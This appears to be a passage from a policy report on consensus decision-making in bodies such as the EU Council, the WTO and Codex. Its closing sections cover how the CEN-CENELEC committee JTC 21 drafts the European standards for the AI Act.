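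The model assumes that the opponents can't talk to each other. In a real committee, they can agree on who will speak, or take turns from one meeting to the next, so that someone always objects. A chair can achieve the same result by asking each member in turn. If nobody has objected yet, the last opponent to answer knows that nobody else will, and objects because *L* is larger than *c*. The earlier opponents can foresee this and may keep quiet. The text still fails, but the whole burden of objecting then falls on the last opponent.

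The model also assumes that one objection is enough to block a decision. Where a chair can set a lone objection aside, as in an ISO/IEC committee, opponents have little reason to speak unless they expect others to object too. In the model, by contrast, members stay silent because they expect somebody else to object.

### Ministers who keep quiet

Outside the laboratory, there is evidence from the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states adopt EU laws. Ministers who disagree with a law seldom vote no, even though most laws need only a qualified majority and they could do so without blocking anything.

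The political scientist Stéphanie Novak interviewed negotiators in the Council of the European Union for *The Silence of Ministers* (2013). She argues that ministers who oppose a law stay silent mainly to avoid blame. Once a minister sees that a majority supports the law, voting against it publicly will not stop it and will only show people at home that their government fought and lost. If the minister says nothing, the law looks like something the government accepted and perhaps helped to shape.

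On one account, publishing votes can make ministers more reluctant to oppose a law, because most would rather not publicize a defeat. The usual purpose of publication is to let citizens see who opposed what. Ministers do have a reason to vote no if their voters admire a fight. David Cameron, for example, chose to lose openly in 2014 because the defeat was useful to him at home.

Other members also put pressure on dissenters. According to Krick, a delegate who presses for a vote too early may face more confrontational colleagues in later negotiations, so those who break the habit of consensus are usually very inexperienced, very powerful, unusually bold, or not dependent on the group's approval.

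Novak's findings apply most directly to bodies where a single opponent can't stop the text, such as CEN or ISO when national bodies vote. When a minister does have a veto, voters can blame the minister for not using it against a bad text, and other governments can blame the minister for using it. We can't tell from her interviews which kind of blame matters more.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of what others might think or do. An opponent who stays silent because of social pressure does this while still thinking the text is bad. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's doubter, by contrast, approves because the approval of others is evidence that the text is sound.

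Kuran studies what happens when many people hide their dissent at once. Each sees no opposition and concludes that they would be alone in objecting. Suppose six committee members dislike a text, but each will object only after a certain number of others have. Two of them need one other person to object first, and the other four need two, three, four and five people respectively. Nobody will go first, so the chair hears no objections.

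Suppose a bad morning leads one of the two least hesitant members to object anyway. The other then objects too, which is enough for the member who was waiting for two, and so on until all six have objected. Private opinions have hardly changed, but a text that seemed to have everyone's support now faces six opponents. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the collapse of the communist governments of eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of their opponents. An open protest, such as those by some AI standards experts, can start the same process by showing others that they are not alone.

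In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, one objection makes the others unnecessary. Which pattern a committee follows depends on what the first objection achieves. Other opponents don't need to object if it has already blocked the text, but they have a reason to join in if the chair is still deciding whether it is important enough to do so.

### Ways to dissent without blocking

Organizations have developed several ways for a member to let a text pass without seeming to agree with all of it.

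A state that joins a treaty can often attach a reservation, which excludes or changes the legal effect of certain provisions for that state. An explanatory statement sets out how a member understands the text, or why the member did not oppose it, but does not change anyone's obligations. Council members can have such statements entered in the minutes.

Members can also record their disagreement in the text. The G20 leaders' joint declaration from Hamburg in 2017 took note of the United States' decision to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement and stated that the other members considered the agreement irreversible. All the leaders could accept the document because it described their disagreement. A footnote can record a smaller dispute, for example by naming the delegations that wanted a different figure.

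The effect of an abstention depends on how the organization counts votes. In ISO/IEC ballots, abstentions are not counted. When the Council of the EU decides by qualified majority, an abstention has the same effect as a no, because the law needs the support of a fixed share of all member states. When the Council must be unanimous, an abstention doesn't prevent adoption. In foreign policy, a state can also use constructive abstention, formally declaring that it will not apply a decision but accepts that the decision binds the EU. If at least a third of the states, with at least a third of the population, abstain in this way, the decision fails.

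A member can also leave the room while the others decide. Viktor Orbán did this in December 2023, when the other 26 EU leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. He opposed the talks and criticised the decision in public afterwards.

Ways to dissent without blocking a standard make it easier to disagree, so members should stay silent less often, and their silence should be a better sign that they agree. These options also make it easier for the other members to go ahead. A delegate who might have held out for a stricter safety test may settle for a sentence in the minutes, which doesn't protect anyone from an untested system. But a record of who disagreed and why gives the next revision of the standard a starting point.

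Standards offer fewer outlets for dissent than treaties do. CEN's members must publish every standard it adopts, so a national body can't accept one with a reservation about a single clause.

### What silence leaves unknown

When a group decides without counting votes, outsiders can mistake even one member's domination of all the others for agreement. Krick points out that people who assume every member supports such a decision may be surprised when it proves less binding than it looked.

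An outsider learns less from silence when members have more to lose by objecting. Suppose you think it equally likely that nobody opposes a text and that six members do, and you then hear that there were no objections. If the six face the volunteer's dilemma with *L* = 5 and *c* = 1, where *c* is what a member loses by objecting, they all stay silent only 14.5% of the time, so the chance that there are six hidden opponents falls from 50% to about 13%. If *c* is 4, it falls only to 43%. If *c* is more than 5, opponents never object, and the chance remains 50%.

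Complete agreement can be a reason for suspicion. *When Consensus Acquits* considers panels of judges that somebody may have captured, for example by bribery or pressure. An honest panel and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when they are unanimous, whereas a few dissenting votes suggest that the judges were free to disagree. The paper uses this to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. The same reasoning applies to a committee that has adopted hundreds of resolutions without a recorded objection, because members may face serious consequences for objecting. This does not mean that a standards body should reject every text that all its members support.

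To find out what members think, somebody has to ask them without revealing their answers to the other members. A US research project on hung juries did this with about 3,500 jurors in four large urban courts. *A Jury of One* describes how the researchers asked jurors after each trial for their opinions and the verdict they personally preferred. Comparing these answers with the official verdicts can reveal jurors who went along with a decision they disagreed with. However, jurors who have just argued for days may remember their earlier views as closer to the verdict than they were.

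A standards committee could collect similar information fairly easily by polling members anonymously on the main disputed clauses before the discussion and again after the decision. A change in the positions members stated aloud would suggest persuasion if their anonymous answers changed too, and pressure if they didn't. The poll could also ask about alternatives, because a member who accepts "should test" in the final text may still have preferred "must test".

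Minutes can help too, if they list approvals, abstentions and absences separately and give the reason for each objection and the committee's answer. Successive drafts and the comments on them show which requirements were removed and at whose request. But a record that names people makes objecting harder for anyone who fears blame, and an anonymous one prevents citizens from checking what their own national body did. Publishing the totals from an anonymous poll of experts alongside the named votes of national bodies would avoid some of this conflict, because the experts could answer freely while the national bodies remained accountable for their votes.

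## Whether outcomes follow the majority

A committee can adopt a text without opposition even if the text is far from what most of its members wanted. To measure how far, researchers have to know what each member wanted and decide what counts as "following the majority".

### Three predictions for one committee

Suppose a committee is deciding how strictly developers must test an AI system, on the same 100-point scale as before. The fallback is 0, and the five members prefer 10, 60, 70, 80 and 90.

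If the members can freely propose amendments and vote by simple majority, they will adopt 70, the median. If every member pulls the text towards its own preference with equal force, the text will end up at the mean, 62. If each member has a veto, the member at 10 will accept at most 20, which is as far from 10 as the fallback is, so the text will be between 10 and 20.

We can't tell from the final vote which of these happened. Four of the members prefer 20 to having no standard, and the one at 10 finds the two equally good. The five could therefore adopt 20 unanimously, even though the other four would have preferred any standard between 20 and 100. Four of the five would also approve a text at 100 if the only alternative were no standard. A majority can therefore support a text that is far from what the majority wanted.

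Researchers instead find out the members' preferences, work out what each theory predicts, and compare the predictions with the adopted text. If this committee adopts 60, the mean is off by 2 points, the median by 10 and the veto prediction by at least 40. One decision could match a prediction by chance, so researchers average the errors over many decisions. Even then, the mean and the median are often too close to tell apart, as they are here, but either is much easier to distinguish from the veto prediction.

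### Averages in Brussels

The political scientist Robert Thomson and colleagues ran a large test of this kind for *The European Union Decides*, a 2006 book on how the EU makes ordinary laws. According to Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, the team identified 162 disputed issues in 66 European Commission proposals from the period when the EU had 15 members. They interviewed practitioners who knew the negotiations and used the answers to place each government, the Commission and the European Parliament on a scale for each issue. They also recorded how much each one cared about the issue and where the final law fell on the scale.

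Several groups of researchers then tried to predict the outcomes. Some used procedural models, which are based on who can propose, amend and block under the legal rules. Others used bargaining models, which focus on the negotiations before the vote, and some combined the two. The book's closing chapter, *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006), reports that the bargaining models predicted best and the procedural models worst. Mixed models did worse the more procedure they included.

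The best of them all was the compromise model, which is a weighted average:

predicted outcome = Σ(*x* × *p* × *s*) / Σ(*p* × *s*).

Here *x* is a participant's preferred outcome, *p* is its power, and *s* is the salience of the issue, or how much the participant cares about it. If all five members of our committee have equal power and care equally, the prediction is 62. If the member at 10 cares three times as much as each of the others, the prediction falls to 330/7, or about 47, so in this model a determined member can move the text a good deal but can't dictate it.

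The political scientist Christopher Achen gave a reason why hard bargaining should end in an average by showing that the weighted average approximates the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction in game theory. In its simplest form, that solution is the text that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the fallback.

Suppose a member's loss from a text *t* is *s*(*t* − *x*)², and every member suffers a large loss, *D*, if they fail to agree. A member's gain from agreeing is then *D* − *s*(*t* − *x*)². Maximising the product of the gains, each raised to the power *p*, is the same as maximising the sum of *p* × log(*D* − *s*(*t* − *x*)²). When *D* is large, this sum is close to a constant minus Σ*ps*(*t* − *x*)²/*D*. The text that maximises the product is therefore close to the one that minimises Σ*ps*(*t* − *x*)², which is the average of the members' *x* values weighted by *ps*.

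For safety standards, the important assumption is that every member loses a lot if the group fails to agree. In our committee, the member at 90 loses 8,100 if there is no standard, but the member at 10 loses only 100. The Nash solution calculated directly from these numbers, with equal weights, is about 16, not 62. If each member lost a further 10,000 from failure, as much as it would lose from a text 100 points from its ideal, the solution would rise to about 54. So an average can be a good prediction when every member badly needs an agreement, but a terrible one when some member is happy without one.

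EU governments mostly seem to need agreements, and they also need each other. Schneider and colleagues note that a single dimension explains only about a third of the variation in positions, so governments that are opponents on one law may be allies on the next. A government that uses the voting rules to defeat an opponent today may want that opponent's help next month. By contrast, explicit trades between pairs of participants didn't appear to help the group much. In the model of such trades, they harmed third parties about twice as much as they benefited them.

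The compromise model is the most accurate of the models, but none is very accurate. Golub reports typical errors of 17 to 27 points on the 100-point scale, and cites Achen's finding that the plain mean of the positions does just as well. Errors that large are too big to distinguish an EU outcome of 62 from one of 70. But the models based most literally on blocking rights did worst, which counts against the idea that the least willing government usually sets the level.

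On issues that legally required unanimity, the compromise model gives each government equal power, and its average error was between 17 and 19 points. On issues that a qualified majority could decide, the error was between 23 and 27 points. A formal veto therefore didn't push outcomes further from the average. The two groups aren't directly comparable, though, because many of the unanimity issues concerned justice and home affairs, while the majority issues were largely about agriculture and the internal market.

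Golub also found that governments with more votes did no better at getting what they wanted, and sometimes did worse. Finland, for example, did better than France, Germany and Italy. He used an algorithm that imitates evolution to search for the power scores that would best fit the outcomes. The new scores reduced the errors by 12% to 68%, depending on the procedure, but some are hard to believe. For one common procedure, they gave France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom no power. Golub suggests that the model or the data may have a fundamental problem.

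### How often ministers agree

The voting record of the Council of the European Union is a simpler kind of evidence. Scholars have long treated consensus there as more than a habit. Heisenberg (2005), for example, calls it an institution in the title of *The institution of "consensus" in the European Union*.

*The State of Consensus in the EU* (2024), from the Berlin research institute SWP, analyses more than 1,300 public Council votes between December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect, and September 2023. In almost 83% of them no government voted against, although a qualified majority would have been enough. All governments voted in favour in 64% of the votes, and in about 19% some abstained but none voted against. Counting abstentions as consensus is generous, because here they have the same effect as votes against.

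*EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*, by the EU politics consultancy EUmatrix, covers more than 1,700 decisions up to March 2025. Governments decided unanimously more than 70% of the time between 2020 and 2022, but less than 60% by March 2025. An update with data to the end of 2025, *EU Council* (2026), describes the same trend and identifies Hungary as the main dissenter. EUmatrix's percentages aren't comparable with SWP's 83%, because EUmatrix counts unanimous decisions and SWP counts decisions without a vote against.

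The voting rule can't explain this decline, because it stayed the same throughout. EUmatrix's explanation is that governments wanted similar things during the pandemic and at the start of the war in Ukraine, then went back to arguing about budgets, migration and the environment. SWP also found that, after Brexit, 93% of votes on finance had no opposition, compared with only 58% on environmental policy. A high consensus rate can simply mean that ministers are voting on things they agree about.

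It can also mean that the losers have gone quiet to hide their defeat, as an essay in La Vie des idées argues.

The public record covers only the end of the process. Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues explain in *Documentation European Union Council Monitor* that their database contains votes on the final compromise. The Council usually doesn't publish votes on its negotiating position, and a government might have lost the argument at that stage, months earlier. It doesn't publish votes on sanctions either.

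### Proposals that disappear

Both kinds of EU evidence concern proposals that survived. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their project left out proposals the Commission withdrew or governments hadn't settled in time, and that this may have made the EU look more consensual than it is.

Studying only adopted texts could greatly understate the effect of vetoes. Suppose a group considers 100 proposals. In 60 cases, every member prefers the average position to the fallback, and the group adopts the average. In the other 40, at least one member doesn't, and blocks the text. A researcher who studies the adopted texts will find that the average predicted all 60 perfectly, but will miss the 40 cases in which the least willing member decided the outcome. The researcher will also miss some proposals that were never written because their sponsors expected a veto.

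These studies also rely on reconstructed preferences. Schneider and colleagues suspect that the interviewees left out some options that the negotiators had discussed. Practitioners can disagree widely, too. When researchers asked fifteen of them to rate each government's power from 0 to 100, their ratings of Luxembourg ranged from 0 to 95. Positions should be easier to observe than power, but someone who knows how a negotiation ended may remember the participants' starting positions as closer to the outcome than they were.

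Shared views cause a different problem, because every theory then predicts the outcome fairly well. If our five members had preferred 55, 60, 62, 65 and 70, the median would be 62 and the mean 62.4. Even with vetoes, the text would fall between 55 and 70, because having no text would be much worse for all of them. We can learn who has power only from cases in which the theories predict different outcomes. Thomson's team chose disputed issues, which helps with this problem but not with the missing failures.

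### What a possible vote does to a consensus

If four votes out of five are enough, the four members between 60 and 90 can adopt a text at 70 without the member at 10. That member can no longer get 20 by refusing everything. It does better by saying early which parts of the text would hurt it most and offering its support in return for changes. The other four may well agree to move to, say, 62 to keep its goodwill. All five can then announce a consensus without holding a vote.

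SWP interprets the Council's record similarly. Supporters of majority voting mostly want governments to negotiate differently from the start, rather than to outvote anyone regularly. SWP concludes that majority voting already works mainly by pushing governments towards compromise.

The majority also seems to hold back. Four or more governments rarely lose the same vote. SWP found no case in which the majority outvoted Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia together. These four have only about 14% of the EU's population, and it takes 35% to block a law on the population test, so the others could have passed laws without them. Poland and Hungary did lose votes on their own. Other governments seem to keep negotiating when four countries object but go ahead when only two do.

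This restraint doesn't benefit every country equally. Before it left the EU, the United Kingdom was on the losing side in 16% of public votes, while France lost five times in the whole period. A country with unusual preferences can lose fairly often even in a body that reaches consensus more than four times out of five.

None of this proves that the threat of a vote produces the compromise, because governments might compromise out of courtesy anyway. The WTO is a rough comparison, since its rules allow members to vote but they don't. The article *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) criticises consensus there for favouring the status quo and the members best able to keep up a veto, and proposes backing the search for consensus with a "visible shadow of a vote".

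### Equal members and unequal markets

Other kinds of pressure can take the place of a vote. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) examines how consensus worked in the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Members of both were formally equal, and any member could object to a decision.

Steinberg distinguishes law-based bargaining from power-based bargaining. In law-based bargaining, governments stay within the rules and each can refuse a deal that would leave it worse off, so the results benefit everybody and are roughly balanced. In power-based bargaining, they use means from outside the rules, such as access to a large market, which he describes as "invisibly weighting" the process. The results are lopsided, and some members may end up worse off even though they joined the consensus. He finds that governments opened rounds of trade talks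 with law-based bargaining, but powerful governments used their market power to close them, which is when the binding rules are made.

The end of the Uruguay Round in 1994 is the clearest case. The United States and the European Community, the two largest markets, left the old GATT and joined the new WTO, whose members had to accept nearly all of the round's agreements as a package. A developing country that disliked the new patent rules, for example, could still refuse, but the old GATT was worth very little without those two markets.

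In our model, the large members changed the fallback. The member at 10 accepts at most 20 when refusing leaves it with 0 and has no other consequences. If the others can make refusing 40 points worse for it, it will accept anything up to 60. It still has its veto, and an observer would still see a unanimous decision.

This looks different from the EU, where large states did no better than small ones. One likely reason is that an EU government can't easily take its market elsewhere when it dislikes a directive, so size gives it fewer threats to make. The WTO evidence also comes from the final stages of a few huge negotiations, while the EU data cover everyday laws.

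### One objection in Yaoundé

Neither large markets nor large majorities always prevail. At the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, members considered an investment facilitation agreement, which would make it simpler for foreign companies to invest in developing countries. Its supporters wanted to add it to the WTO's legal framework as a plurilateral agreement, which binds only the members that join it, but adding it still required consensus among all WTO members.

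On 28 March, according to the trade newsletter Geneva Watch (2026), 165 of the 166 members supported the decision and India opposed it, so it failed. *Trade* (Kanth, 2026), a report from the conference, mentions only around 130 supporters. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) gives both figures: 129 members issued a joint declaration and 165 were "reportedly in favour". The most likely explanation is again the difference between approval and consent: some 130 members had signed up to the agreement, and about 35 others were willing to let them adopt it.

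India was not always the only objector. *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement*, by the Canadian research institute IISD, recounts that supporters had made a dozen formal requests over two years. India, Turkey and South Africa blocked them until December 2025, when South Africa announced that it would stop. India and Turkey were still objecting shortly before the conference, but by 28 March only India was, so the pressure on objectors evidently worked on two of the three.

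India justified its refusal by arguing that WTO members had never given the group a mandate to negotiate rules on investment. The Indian account in India Shipping News' *The 14th Ministerial Conference of the WTO concluded on March 30, 2026* (2026) calls this a "systemic issue", which India was willing to discuss as part of WTO reform. The worry is reasonable, because if a member lets others write new rules without it, all the important rules may end up being made that way. The Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026) suggests instead that India may have wanted leverage in other disputes. If so, the veto had little to do with the text, and no redrafting would have satisfied India.

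India blocked an agreement that other countries wanted to apply among themselves, even though it would have placed no obligations on India. The others can still apply it outside the WTO, but the World Economic Forum notes that this limits their ability to enforce it.

The same conference also showed that the effect of failing to reach consensus depends heavily on the default. Members did not agree to renew a moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. The moratorium had expired as the conference opened, according to IEP Bocconi's *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*. The lack of consensus therefore ended the old rules on electronic transmissions, although it kept the old rules on investment in place.

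### Two votes about meat

The official result for investment facilitation was "no consensus", with one member opposed. The same words can describe an evenly split body, and outsiders may not learn the difference unless somebody forces a vote. Such votes took place twice at the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards under two United Nations agencies. The Commission prefers to decide by consensus but can adopt a standard by simple majority.

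In July 1995 the Commission considered maximum residue limits for growth hormones, which set how much of each hormone may remain in meat. In a secret vote, 33 delegations were in favour and 29 against, according to Bevilaqua's *The Codex Alimentarius Commission and its Influence*. Bevilaqua writes that the standard covered five growth hormones and bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, but including somatotropin seems to be a mistake. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's official report of the session, *ALINORM 95/37* (1995), lists it as a separate item. The US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report* (2013) states that the Commission had held the somatotropin standard at the last step of its procedure since 1995. So the vote settled the limits for the five hormones, while the dispute over somatotropin was still unresolved 18 years later.

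The vote did not end the European Community's ban on using the hormones as growth promoters, which had been in force since 1988. In October 1995, a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits were not binding on member countries (Hansard, 1995). The United States challenged the ban at the WTO, whose Appellate Body ruled against it in 1998. The EU kept the ban, and the United States imposed retaliatory tariffs.

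The second case concerned ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow more muscle and less fat. Codex members had argued about it for years when, in July 2012, some exporting countries asked for a vote. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) lists three:

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use a secret ballot | 92 | 41 |
| Whether to proceed to a vote on the limits | 68 | 64 |
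| Whether to adopt the limits | 69 | 67 |

Most of the 64 members who didn't want a vote probably opposed the limits, since opponents could keep blocking them as long as the Commission waited for a consensus. *The Empire Shoves Ractopamine Down Our Throats after Razor-Thin Vote*, a hostile column in WholeFoods Magazine, gives a full count that adds up, with 143 ballots including seven abstentions. The limits therefore passed with just over half of the yes and no votes but slightly less than half of all ballots.

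The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) complains that a single vote decided the matter. The limits passed by two votes, 69–67, but if one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed.

The ballot also gives a rare measure of how much opposition stays off the record. USDA reports that the EU and eight other countries entered reservations. The EU had 27 members then, so the reservations covered at most 35 countries. At least 32 of the 67 no votes must have come from other countries, so counting only the reservations would have underestimated the opposition by almost half. Some of these other countries may have spoken against the limits in the debate, but the secret ballot prevents anyone from checking.

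It also isn't clear which majority the result followed, because each country had one vote regardless of its population. The Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012), a note to European ministers, lists China, India and Russia among those that objected along with the EU. Together, the EU and these three countries had well over 40% of the world's population.

Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the vote a big win for the United States, Brazil and Canada, because a Codex limit makes it easier to challenge other countries' import bans. The EU still kept its ban on growth promoters, and other opponents said they wouldn't approve ractopamine. The European Commission argued that standards must be universally accepted to be universally applicable.

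Waiting for consensus had given about half of the members control over the other half for years, and had hidden how evenly they were divided. But the vote produced a standard that many of the losers ignored, roughly as Maggi and Morelli's model of organisations without an enforcer would predict. Codex members still preferred to avoid a repeat. When they disagreed about zilpaterol, a similar drug, they did vote to move the draft forward, but the Commission's chair then reported consultations with nearly 90 members in the hope of reaching a consensus on final adoption (Leprêtre, 2024).

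### Which bodies resemble an AI standards committee

The EU Council is the closest match for CEN and CENELEC, the organisations that develop the European AI standards. Most of the same countries take part, they meet repeatedly, a vote can end a deadlock, and the losing side has to apply the result. CEN also uses the Council's thresholds of 55% of the votes and 65% of the population. Blocking is easier in CEN because Germany, France and Austria could together stop a draft, whereas the Council requires at least four governments to block a law on the population threshold.

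A bigger difference is what the votes represent. Ministers answer to voters and deal with every subject, so they can trade a concession on fisheries for one on transport. A national standards body represents the companies and experts that take part in its work, and usually has less to trade. The Council evidence therefore makes it plausible that a European AI standard will land near the average position of the national bodies, but it does not show how close that position is to what the public or patients want.

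ISO and IEC are more like Codex. Each country has one vote, the documents are technical, and a country can decline to apply them at home, although trade rules discourage this. But the bare majority behind Codex's ractopamine limits would fail in an ISO/IEC ballot. With 136 votes counted, at most 34 can be negative, and the limits had 67 against. A committee evenly split over a safety test will therefore produce no International Standard, and an outsider may have trouble finding out whether one stubborn participant or half the members objected.

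The WTO is a poor guide to either. Its members don't use their right to vote, any one of them can block a decision, and the large ones can threaten to take their trade elsewhere. It is much closer to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single state's objection can also block a decision. Other parts of the United Nations system allow voting, and states that want rules on autonomous weapons have used it in the General Assembly.

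## The European standards for the AI Act

Under the rules of CEN and CENELEC, national bodies can outvote a lone objector, so one country shouldn't be able to hold up a European standard. JTC 21, the joint committee that drafts the standards for the AI Act, still finished its first one more than a year after the deadline. The national bodies had rejected the draft in their first vote.

### From the request to the postponement

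The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of September 2025. The deadline was 30 April 2025. The AI Act was still a proposal when the Commission made the request, and legislators adopted it in June 2024. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final law.

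The Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026, so firms would have had to comply before the standards were ready. In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed to start the duties only once standards and other support were available, according to the December 2025 issue of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes on the committee's work. The proposal also set final dates by which the duties would start in any case.

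Legislators dropped the link to the standards and set fixed dates. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by other EU laws. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were originally due to start.

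Tying the start of the duties to the standards would have given some participants a reason to stall, because they could have delayed the duties, up to the final dates, by holding up the standards. With fixed dates, stalling leaves firms with the same duties and less guidance. But the legislators have now moved the dates once because the standards were late, so a participant might reasonably hope that they will move them again.

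### Two majorities on one committee

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Slides in a Council of the European Union document describe the participants as businesses, researchers, consumers and NGOs who "collectively agree" on the content of the standards. How many participants belong to each group is disputed.

In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, found that 55% of the 143 members it counted came from companies or consultancies. The European Commission, however, wrote in its reply to the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

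Both counts could be right, since they cover different people and use different categories. A self-employed consultant who advises AI companies would count as corporate in the first but might have answered "independent" in the second.

The Commission's figure comes from a survey that the committee ran in spring 2025. Of 195 eligible participants, 146 replied, and ETUC's February 2026 issue warns that they may not be representative. The survey therefore can't show which group has the majority. If 74 of those who replied, just over half, came from outside industry, the outsiders' share of the whole committee could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on how many of the 49 who didn't reply worked in industry.

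A group can supply most of the experts without having most of the influence. A large company can pay a specialist to attend every meeting and comment on every draft. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on standards in all fields, and ANEC, which represents consumers, receives €1.37 million. Some of the smaller organisations still hold important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, runs Working Group 2, where experts write both the quality-management and the risk-management standards. ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group.

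The Commission gave two main answers to the charge that industry dominates. First, turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know the technology, many of whom work in industry. Second, companies are the main users of the standards, so the Commission finds it reasonable that they take an active part. These are good reasons to include companies, but the complaint was that large technology companies are overrepresented, and neither reason shows what share would be too large.

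Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission objected that those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a fair objection to copying all the rules, but a weaker one to the narrower demand that consultants name their clients, because an expert can disclose a client and still take part.

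### What outsiders can find out

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her view, the drafters have to make discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones, which makes it more important to know who they are.

It is hard to find out who the experts work for. The Commission said that the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer. When participants use information from meetings that isn't in the official minutes, a code of conduct bars them from revealing who took part or whom those people work for without consent. The public can't read the minutes.

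The dispute is about when a standard becomes law. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argues that the ruling applies only after it has cited a standard in the Official Journal, because the text has no legal effect before then. It therefore regards drafts and minutes as ordinary working papers, and says releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

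The committee decides whether a safety test is a requirement or a recommendation before the standard is cited in the Official Journal. The public can read and comment on a draft during the Enquiry, but the draft doesn't show which requirements the working group removed or who wanted them removed.

In April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make CEN and CENELEC more open. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make sure the standards are developed more transparently, though an Ombudsman can't compel the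 Commission to comply.

### The October 2025 package

The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work in autumn 2025. On 30 September they stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through the Enquiry. Between 14 and 16 October they adopted a further package of measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes as exceptional and temporary.

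It had two main parts. First, the Boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive those drafts "for information and final comments". Second, if a draft passed its Enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a Formal Vote and leave the Enquiry comments for the next version.

The normal rules already let a committee skip the Formal Vote if it makes no technical changes after a positive Enquiry. The Boards changed how a draft is handled when it passes the Enquiry but receives comments worth acting on.

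| Chance to object | Normal procedure | Under the package |
|---|---|---|
| In the working group | Experts argue over the text until the group agrees | For six drafts, a small group finishes the text and the others comment on it |
| In the Enquiry | National bodies vote, and the public can comment | The same |
| After a positive Enquiry | The committee can still change the text in response to comments | Comments wait for the next version |
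| In a Formal Vote after a positive Enquiry | Required if the committee makes technical changes | None |
| After a negative Enquiry | The committee revises the text and holds another vote | The same |

Experts in the working groups stood to lose the most influence over the draft. Normally, an expert who sees a serious flaw can keep objecting until the group deals with it. With "final comments", the expert can point out the flaw, but the people who finish the draft decide what to do about it.

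National bodies kept the Enquiry vote, but the package changed the effect of voting yes. Normally, a country that objects to only one clause of a draft can vote yes, ask for a change and hope to get it before publication. Under the package, a yes vote helps to publish the clause as it stands, so a country that wants the change in this version has to vote no.

Suppose 29 national bodies vote: 15 support the draft as it stands, 11 would support it with one amendment, and three oppose it. In a normal Enquiry, the 11 might vote yes with comments, and the draft would pass by 26 to three. If they vote no instead, it gets 15 of 29 votes, or 52%, and fails CEN's 55% threshold. A measure meant to save a vote could therefore make a second one necessary.

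Some of the committee's experts objected, according to ETUC's November 2025 issue. One worry is that a few people could rewrite passages that many others had spent years negotiating. CEN and CENELEC answered that the group would only help to consolidate the drafts, that every draft would go back to its working group, and that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone. These assurances address people's ability to be heard better than their ability to stop a text they think is wrong.

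The committee's chair then worked with the heads of the working groups and the project leaders on an implementation plan, which ETUC describes as taking the concerns into account. In the following months the working groups continued to examine objections to several drafts, but the new calendar set strict time limits for handling comments. For the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, the editor's answers went out in December 2025 and experts had until 4 January to ask the group to reconsider them, a deadline that anyone on holiday over the New Year could easily have missed. The group met on 7 and 9 January.

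### A unanimous text that lost its vote

On 14 October 2025, the day the Boards began their meeting, Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on the text of the quality-management standard. It describes how a company that provides AI systems should organise itself to comply with the Act: who is responsible, what to document, how to test and monitor a system, and what to do when something goes wrong. The standard was the first of the requested drafts to go to an Enquiry.

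The Enquiry was due to close on 22 January 2026, and the draft failed. It missed both CEN thresholds, one for the share of members in favour and one for the share of the population those members represent. National bodies and others submitted 1,288 comments.

One or two countries can't have caused this alone. Three large countries can defeat a draft on the population test, but for it to fail on the number of members too, at least 14 of the 29 members from the European Economic Area must have voted against it, assuming all 29 voted.

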